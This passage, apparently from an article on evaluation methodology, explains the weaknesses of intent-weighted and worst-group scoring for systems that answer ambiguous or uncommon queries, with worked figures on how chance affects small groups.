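Both broader scores improve while the number of correct answers to uncommon requests falls from six to three.

Scoring by intent gives a system credit for each meaning it serves, but testers can include only the meanings they have thought of, and they can miss many. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used for clarifying questions, up to five people had originally supplied answers for each query. When annotators later looked specifically for ambiguity, they found 2.6 times as many answers to the ambiguous queries. Weighting each meaning by its share of users also lets a system fail on a rare meaning with almost no effect on its score.

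A tester can instead report the score of the worst-served group, so that good results elsewhere don't hide a failure. This works only if failures are concentrated in some of the groups. People of every age and dialect ask unusual questions, so grouping users by age or dialect could give every group a similar score. Grouping queries by the kind of word that makes them specific, such as a negation or a rare name, would reveal more.

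Chance also affects scores more when groups are smaller. If a system is right 80 percent of the time for each of 50 groups, and the test has 30 queries per group, the worst group will typically score about 63 percent by chance. The worst-group score also leaves out accuracy on all the other groups. In the example, an update that raised accuracy on the uncommon requests from 20 to 23 percent would count as an improvement even if accuracy on the other 970 queries fell from 91 to 60 percent.
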